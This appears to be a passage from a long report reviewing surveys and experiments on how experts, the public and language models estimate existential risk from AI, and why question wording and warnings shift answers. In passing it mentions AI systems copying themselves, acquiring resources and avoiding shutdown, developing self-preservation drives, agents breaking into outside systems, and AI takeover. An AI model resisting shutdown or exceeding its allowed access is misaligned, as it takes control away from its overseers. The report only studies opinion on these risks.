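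The raters found the AI more compassionate in every experiment. In the first comparison with the hotline volunteers, the AI's replies averaged 4.08 out of 5 and the volunteers' replies averaged 3.47. The AI led by 0.83 points when raters did not know who had written each reply, and by 0.38 when they did. Raters preferred the AI's reply 74% of the time without this information and 62% of the time with it.

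This is an impressive result for the machine, but the comparison favored it. The volunteers had trained for telephone calls, not written messages, and only five of them supplied replies. The raters were also judging replies to other people's troubles, and people in distress might want something different. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the finding in its title and also describes an earlier experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the author labels were assigned at random. Participants rated the replies as more empathetic when the label named a human author.

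People can find a reply compassionate without believing that its author cares. Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked about the words of the replies, and they had instructed GPT-4 to be empathetic. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They gave AI systems higher ratings for the ability to do right or wrong, so people may hold a machine morally responsible without thinking it has any feelings.

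Kind replies could still make people less afraid of AI. Someone who gets sympathetic advice from a chatbot every day has a more vivid reason to think the AI is benevolent than someone who reads a paragraph about OmegaAI. The compassion experiments didn't test this, because they included no questions about danger.

### From danger ratings to risk estimates

A danger rating doesn't show how likely a participant thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who moves from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale might have doubled their estimate of the chance of extinction, or might never have thought about extinction. "Dangerous" could refer to lost jobs, bad medical advice or a war. Myers and Everett measured danger with a single question in each study, so they could not tell these fears apart.

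The word "moral" is just as vague. Myers and Everett (2025) found in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people expect AI advisers to favour whatever produces the most good overall, and that they distrust advisers who reason this way. Someone might therefore call a machine highly moral and still fear that it would sacrifice a few people to help many.

The participants in Myers and Everett's nine studies were mostly British adults who take online surveys, and people in other countries may make different assumptions about machines. The participants were also responding to a few paragraphs about a fictional system and had no reason to think hard about their answers. People who follow AI closely may have more settled opinions, although participants who said they knew more about AI gave ratings broadly similar to everyone else's.

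The ratings still help in judging how much goodness people infer from intelligence. Participants' morality ratings bear mainly on the chance that a capable machine has harmful aims. In the illustrative calculation, that chance had to fall about tenfold to cancel the effect of greater competence. If most participants had inferred that much goodness, the danger ratings should have held steady or fallen in every study. But they rose by most of a point or more in the three pilots that began with something like present-day AI, which suggests that the typical participant inferred too little goodness to offset the machine's greater power.

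Participants in these studies did not also rate nuclear war or pandemics, so the experiments can't show whether seeing AI as more competent would make people rank it higher among the catastrophes they fear.

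## What divides specialists who give high and low estimates

Specialists who disagree about the risk from AI can agree that machines will become very capable this century. In the most detailed study of such a disagreement, the two sides differed much more about how soon capable machines would gain power over people and whether people could stop them from doing harm. On average, AI researchers expect more good and less danger from AI than the public does.

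### Eight weeks of argument

Karger and colleagues found that neither side moved the other much in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. In April and May 2023, the institute followed it up by bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI, a project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

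The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. Under this definition, a world in which machines ruled over billions of comfortable people would not count as a catastrophe.

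Participants read background material, argued online and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
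| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap is no evidence of how much specialists in general disagree. The gap barely closed. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", which is not clearly a more optimistic view. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

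### Capable machines without power

Both groups thought that "powerful AI", which would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, would probably exist by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. Whether developers build a very capable system is the first of the four factors in a risk estimate, and it therefore explains almost none of the gap. The groups' final median risk estimates differ by a factor of about 167. If the other three factors contributed equally, the concerned group's figure for each would be about five and a half times the sceptics'.

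Most of the disagreement seems to have concerned the earlier steps, where a system has harmful aims and people fail to control it. The organisers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%, a 32-fold difference. Dividing each group's median for existential catastrophe by these figures suggests that the concerned group expected about five in eight such disasters to become existential catastrophes, while the sceptics expected about one in eight, a fivefold difference. The calculation is rough, partly because a slow catastrophe might never kill 60% of people within five years.

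The two groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. The typical sceptic therefore expected people to stay in charge for centuries alongside machines that could outthink them at nearly everything. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. Some sceptics argued that AI would need physical as well as cognitive abilities to displace humans, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people.

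The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people report very low well-being, and the median sceptic gave 30%. These outcomes include harm from misuse, so the agreement isn't specifically about rogue AI. Still, someone who gives a low estimate for this century may be worried about later ones. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

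Beliefs about machine competence still divide specialists. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement, and the first is how long AI will take to far exceed people in all relevant domains. A machine that beats people at 95% of cognitive work may still be far from superintelligence. The other three sources are how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond.

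### What would change their minds

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and mostly looked for ones that would be answered by 2030. The best crux for narrowing the gap between high and low estimates was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

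Even this question wouldn't narrow the gap by much. For a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake at 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael at 22.9% (both aliases), the expected reduction was about one percentage point. If testers found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening the gap. It would narrow only if testers found nothing, because Yael would then drop to 19.4%. Blake was unusually hard to move. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance.

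Settling many of the usual topics of debate, including AI's near-term effects on the economy, would do little to narrow the disagreement. Learning whether AI had solved new mathematical problems would slightly widen the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides, so AI's mathematical successes in 2026 may not have brought the two sides any closer.

The groups reacted most differently to a question about the alignment problem, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 someone would find a theoretical solution that most people who had thought carefully about it would accept. If that happened, the median concerned participant would cut their estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments in general, and experts chosen by the concerned group would have decided whether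 the solution worked, so their answer doesn't necessarily mean they thought a machine's aims were unimportant.

Concerned participants also put a lot of weight on each other's opinions. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. Learning from people one trusts is reasonable, but it means that the estimates of ten worried specialists may not be independent.

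These differences came from two starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within a few decades unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both patterns are real, and people who disagree about which one AI will follow can read the same news for years and still disagree.

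### Tools and agents

A broader survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found a similar division. Its 111 respondents, about a tenth of the people Field emailed, had graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning, and two-thirds were academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

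The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The table shows average answers to five of the statements. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

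| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation and control drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

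Of these statements, safety researchers and academics differed most over the off switch, somewhat less over how soon and by what methods AGI would arrive, and least over whether advanced systems would develop drives of their own. As far as such a small sample can show, these experts disagree more about whether people could control advanced AI than about what it would aim for. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people, most of whom Field knew through a safety fellowship.

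Unlike the forecasters, Field's groups disagreed about capability. Differences in wording may explain this, because someone can doubt that existing methods will produce AGI and still expect AGI by 2100.

The two clusters also overlap more than you would expect from their names. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and often hears others put it at 50% could consistently hold both views.

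### Does ignorance explain low estimates?

Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the arguments they reject. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The difference looks larger for "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Only 15% of those who knew that subject fairly well thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

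Knowledge may make people worry, but being worried also leads people to read about the risks. Safety researchers know these terms because of their work, and many chose that work because they were already concerned, so this group alone could produce part of the correlation. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could say that ignorance of engineering causes the worry, with about as much justification as saying that knowledge of safety terms does.

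Two reading experiments offer a better test. Field gave each respondent one of four short passages, including a warning about AI by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and no passage had a clearly different effect from the others. A few minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project typically worked for 80 hours, which included reading a long series of essays on the danger and questioning specialists. Their median estimate still rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, so unfamiliarity does not explain their low estimates, though it might explain those of some researchers.

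### Why only 3% name extinction

Both studies attracted people willing to spend time on AI risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) looked at AI researchers more generally. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and the paper analysed 4,260 responses. Of those who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or the effect on jobs (7.1%).

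This result is compatible with a substantial estimate of the risk, because each person named only their greatest worry. A researcher who puts extinction by AI at 5% and is almost certain that AI will spread misinformation might well name misinformation, since it is already happening. If all 3,718 respondents thought this way, none would have named extinction, although their average estimate would be 5%. The median estimate AI researchers gave for extinction or permanent disempowerment in the 2023 survey was also 5%.

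O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and think its question hid how varied the researchers' views were. That is a reason to distrust the 5% estimate, but the new survey can't provide a lower one because it had no question asking for an estimate. It is good evidence that extinction is not a priority for most AI researchers.

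The 3.4% also leaves out some people who worried about something close to rogue AI. Other categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer could fall into up to three categories, so the combined share is between 4% and about 10%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the responses, answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not" but also points out that a larger group worried about control or alignment.

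Researchers who expected very capable machines worried about them more. Just over half of the sample agreed that AGI is inevitable. About 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as a concern, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype. Yet those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The worried and the impatient may be different people, so expecting AGI could make some researchers more worried and others more eager.

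### Researchers and the public

In surveys, AI experts are usually more optimistic about AI than the public. Only 9% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 73% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. For medical care, the figures are 84% and 44%. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

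Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin about Pew's surveys of the public and AI experts. According to his summary, the public fears that AI will weaken core human abilities and that nobody can control it, and the gap between this view and the experts' optimism is like "night and day". However, O'Donovan and colleagues note that in Pew's comparison of the public with 1,013 AI experts, both groups wanted more regulation.

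Brauner and colleagues' German study is more useful for identifying which beliefs differ, because the public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany and the Netherlands, rated the same 71 possible developments. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* gives the average likelihood ratings on a scale from −100 (very unlikely) to 100 (very likely).

| Within ten years, AI... | Experts: likelihood | Public: likelihood |
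|---|---|---|
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | 25 | 30 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 |
| acts according to moral concepts | 11 | −32 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

The experts and the public gave similar answers about whether AI would surpass human abilities, though the experts were more doubtful about superhuman intelligence. They differed much more on whether AI would act morally and whether people would keep control. Across all 71 developments, the experts gave higher average ratings than the public for likelihood (25 versus 13) and benefit (15 versus −5), and lower ones for risk (19 versus 35). Low expectations of AI therefore can't fully explain why the experts saw less risk.

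These ratings are not probabilities. The public's rating of −20 for the destruction of humanity corresponds to the third of six points on the original scale, and someone who chose that point could mean 30% or 1%. The risk ratings are even harder to interpret. The public rated AI that supervises people's private lives riskier (67) than AI that destroys humanity (42), presumably because surveillance seemed more likely or easier to imagine.

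The comparison also depends on who counts as an expert. These academics thought destruction was less likely than the public did, but the AI specialists in the forecasting tournament gave a median extinction probability of 3%, and the few safety researchers in Field's sample firmly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated. Experts recruited through university departments will be less worried than those recruited through safety fellowships.

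Experts may also be better at seeing both the dangers and the benefits of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study by Luye Bao and colleagues that classed 41% of AI scientists, but only 21% of the public, as seeing both high risks and high benefits.

### Optimism about competence and estimates of danger

Among specialists, greater confidence in machine competence mostly goes with more concern. In Field's study, safety researchers were the most likely to think existing methods could produce AGI. In the London team's study, participants who believed in AGI named existential risk or alignment more often than those who didn't. The concerned forecasters expected AI to overtake humans four centuries earlier than the sceptics did. But a comparison of researchers with the public shows the opposite pattern, at least in the German study.

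Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose a researcher gives the four factors probabilities of 0.9, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.2, and a member of the public gives them 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The researcher's estimate of the probability of extinction is 0.18% and the other person's is 1.2%, because the researcher is more confident about the machine's aims and about human control. Comparing the two groups can't show how believing in machine competence affects a person's estimate, because the groups differ in too many other ways.

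*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Anthropic published in October, avoids part of this problem by looking within each group. It found that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, who largely agreed about what AI could already do.

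People who join an AI company probably already expect a lot from AI, but they may also have seen more of what it can do. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of the AI company staff.

Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong among insiders and ordinary Americans. So greater confidence in machine competence goes with expecting more of one kind of harm. But a machine can put people out of work by doing exactly what its owner wants, so a worker can expect higher unemployment without having any view about whether the machine has harmful aims or whether anyone could switch it off.

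For rogue AI itself, the surveys show much less about how these beliefs are related among the public. In the German study, the developments people thought more likely were not reliably the ones they thought riskier. The correlation was 0.15 for the public and 0.04 for the experts, and chance could explain either. But these figures compare developments, not people, so they can't show whether someone who expects more capable machines also thinks humanity is in more danger.

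## How question wording, warnings and events change the answers

How a pollster asks about extinction can affect the answer as much as the respondent's beliefs about machines do. In one experiment, showing people examples of rare events lowered their estimates of the risk from AI almost a million-fold. Headlines and lectures can change answers too. Americans were already growing more negative about AI before researchers at Anthropic warned publicly of extinction in September 2026. Pollsters mostly asked new questions after that, so their results can't show how much the warnings changed people's estimates.

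### Three versions of one question

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Nearly every participant answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about the probability of human extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

| What would cause this outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
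|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could have this result, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the researchers who read about loss of control gave a median twice as high. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because the groups were large and random and the 2022 edition of the survey produced the same two medians. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture, and expertise in AI evidently doesn't prevent this mistake. Naming a cause seems to have had the same effect when YouGov asked Americans about extinction in general and then about extinction by nuclear weapons.

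Another question asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 9% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. This is lower than the 16.2% in the table, though it should have been higher because the question took very capable machines for granted. Dividing up the 100% may have reminded people that things could also go well.

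Wording also affected how competent the researchers expected machines to become. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Two studies that seem to disagree about how much specialists expect of machines may therefore differ only in how their questions were worded.

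### Objections to the survey

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers said that a survey by AI Impacts leaned towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that some required people to assume that machines will surpass humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, partly because the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously.

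Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that there should be at least one survey about it. She answered the charge of bias by saying that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that opinions at AI Impacts vary more than people think.

The results don't support the two complaints about wording. None of the three extinction questions required people to assume that superhuman machines would exist, and the question that did produced a lower average. The question that came closest to naming a mechanism, loss of control, produced the highest average. But Dietterich also has a broader doubt, that most respondents analysed the risk carefully, and the inconsistent answers suggest he is right.

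Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was more concerned about who replied. She noted that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that busy senior people were less likely to answer. Only 15% of the researchers who received the invitation responded. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague and offered $50 to reduce this problem, and their checks found no large bias. In the extreme case where everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, the mean for the first question would drop from 16.2% to about 2.4%, and the median to zero.

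### Earlier machines, unchanged estimates

The 2022 and 2023 surveys are a partial test of whether researchers become more afraid when they expect more of machines. In the 14 months between them, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their mean extinction estimates barely changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2% on the first question and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the question about control. The average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

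This is evidence against a simple link between expecting capable machines sooner and giving a higher risk estimate, but it is not strong, because only about 150 people answered each extinction question in 2022. The questions also had no deadline, so a researcher could expect the same machines earlier without thinking them more dangerous.

AI has since advanced faster than many forecasters expected, notably in mathematics, so researchers answering the same questions today might expect much more of machines. The earlier comparison gives little reason to assume their estimates of extinction risk would rise accordingly.

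### Examples of very rare events

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect of wording when it asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. According to Grace and colleagues, people who saw the odds of some low-probability events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in another format. For comparison, 1 in 20 million is six orders of magnitude lower than 1 in 20.

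A likely explanation is that most people start with a feeling, such as "very unlikely", and then have to find a number for it. On a percentage scale, 1% or 5% seems suitably small. But someone who learns that an American has about a one-in-a-million chance of being struck by lightning in a given year can see that 5% is enormous by comparison, and that they can choose a much smaller number. They have learned which numbers people use for events that almost never happen, but their feeling about AI may not have changed.

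The lower estimates may be no more accurate than the higher ones. People shown the odds of freak accidents may assume that the right answer is also one in several million, just as people given a percentage scale assume it is a few per cent. Nobody can check either answer, and the experiment mainly shows that many people have no definite probability in mind. Changing the format made a difference thousands of times larger than the gap between the worried and sceptical forecasters who argued for eight weeks, whose median estimates differed by a factor of 167.

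A coarse scale can also distort a ranking. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet. A person who agreed with Ord but never answered below 1% would give 10% for AI and 1% for each of the others. AI would still rank first, but it would look ten times as likely as an asteroid or comet catastrophe instead of 100,000 times. Nuclear war would tie with the asteroid or comet.

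Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers might show a similar effect, though their training with numbers might reduce it. They also report that participants who had thought most about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, and infer that more examples of rare events probably would not lower those estimates radically. This inference is weak because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to think about it.

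### Why language models agree on 10%

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how language models answered on 6 November 2026 when asked the first of the three extinction questions word for word. The analysis covers 241 models from 33 developers, and each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offers. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of researchers who answered the same question in 2023 gave estimates from 0% to 70%.

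Agreement among the 241 models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had each studied the problem separately, because language models learn from much of the same text, including published surveys about AI risk, and developers adjust their answers in similar ways. Of the explanations that accompanied the estimates, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Shared training leads to shared errors, which averaging can't remove. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the average of all 241 would be about as reliable as the average of two independent estimates.

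More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical answer rising from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. This is not clear evidence that greater intelligence reveals greater danger, because newer models, which also tend to be more capable, did not give higher estimates than older ones. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate either, though it raised the upper end of its plausible range.

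Kauk used a single English prompt, and different wording might change the models' answers, as it changed the researchers' answers. The results are more useful as a guide to what people are likely to read if they ask a chatbot about the risk. Someone who asks three chatbots and gets roughly 10% each time may think that experts have settled the matter, although human experts disagree widely.

### Headlines and a public lecture

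Warnings can make people more afraid of AI. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three experiments, also summarised by DIZH, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others headlines about discrimination and misinformation or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased fear of it, but participants still worried more about biased decisions and lost jobs.

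These experiments measured concern, so they don't show whether the headlines made extinction seem more probable. A survey at Harvard University in March 2026 asked about probability. Nate Soares, co-author of *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on the book's argument. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections and drawing out the case, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

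The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience chose the same band both times. The average change was largest among people who had heard only a little about the subject.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
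| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because they learned something, or because any argument sounds strong before one has heard the replies to it. The drop in the experts' estimates comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence. Self-described experts had started with estimates similar to everyone else's, which suggests that those who already knew the arguments had taken them into account.

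The starting estimates can't be generalized to the wider public, because people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title and had to assume, when answering, that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. That assumption removes one of the main ways humanity might avoid disaster. The audience may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though the poll was anonymous. Nobody surveyed them again weeks later, so the effect might have faded.

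### Belief without action

Raising someone's estimate of the danger doesn't necessarily make them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to find out which were most likely to mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who include campaigners trying to build public pressure for AI policy, offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The third could also help explain why nuclear war frightens people more. When the television film *The Day After* aired in 1983, its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, but there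 has been no AI takeover for people to remember.

The poor result for existential risk doesn't establish any of these reasons. A simpler possibility is that many people think extinction by AI is unlikely and so see no need to campaign against it. Online searches also fit several explanations. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low for years, but interest in AI regulation rose in August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. People may have responded because the deaths had already happened, or because the reports were about children and families.

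In Jain's survey for The Argument, an online magazine, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but almost all of them left it out of their top two issues. Only about 2% of all voters both thought extinction by AI was likely and put AI in their top two, so most of the 6% who put it there did not think it was likely to cause extinction.

### Why people reject the 2023 statement

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities put the statement to Americans that year, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In a YouGov poll of voters that July, 70% agreed with it. Evidently, who answers a poll can affect the results even when the wording stays the same.

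Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed into categories that could overlap.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
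| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason was that other problems mattered more, an answer the statement invited by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people who gave this reason mentioned climate change, which the statement left out. Some of them might still support action on AI. Respondents younger than the median age were much more likely than older ones to give this reason (43% against 28%).

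Doubts about competence were fairly common if "not yet" counts as one, but hardly anyone said that AI could never do such harm. Belief in benevolent machines was not among the main reasons people gave. Participants in Myers and Everett's experiments seemed to assume that a more intelligent machine would be kinder when they rated OmegaAI, but people may not think of this idea when they explain why they are not worried. People are also not always aware of their real reasons, and a comment such as "AI will not cause extinction" could rest on almost any of these reasons.

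### Polls before and after September 2026

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, including Hubinger, said publicly that AI might cause human extinction, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Several polls followed within weeks, which looked like a natural test of how warnings affect people's answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports one that Public First conducted for Politico. Others include CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll. The table compares them with the earlier survey from The Argument.

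| Poll | Date in 2026 | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May–3 June | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% said it was |
| Politico (The Express Tribune) | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% "moderate" |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most were worried |
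| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

People could have given the answers in this table without changing their opinions, even though the figures rise from 27% in June to 63% in mid-September and 73% by the end of the month. Someone who always put the risk at 5% would have told The Argument that extinction was not likely, Politico that the risk was moderate, and Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned. The Politico figures can even suggest a fall, since the 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain are fewer than the 27% who had called extinction likely. The polls also sampled different groups, as The Argument surveyed registered voters and Public First surveyed all adults.

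Quinnipiac provides the best comparison because it asked a question in the same words before and after the warnings. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes as a clear increase from the previous April. In September the figure was 53%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The warnings don't seem to have made people expect more harm in everyday life. They might still have raised estimates of the risk of extinction, since people can find AI useful every day and still fear what it will become.

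Other surveys suggest that public attitudes towards AI had become more negative before September. According to Gallup (2026), Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and young adults became especially sceptical. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that young people's concern was still rising in June. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Even among daily users, 48% were worried. An increase between spring and autumn could therefore be part of an older trend.

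Even a clear jump in September could have had several causes, because the warnings came in the same weeks as news about AI agents that had broken into outside systems. People may have reacted to the incidents, the warnings or the politicians arguing about both. Some Americans also doubted the people giving the warnings. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who spoke of humanity's death were sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders.

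The answers a poll offers also affect how many people seem to want AI development to stop. Politico offered a pause or continued development, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47% chose, while only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in October. All of these results point towards caution, but a campaigner could claim that about a third or about half of the country wants a halt, depending on the poll cited.

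### A political divide

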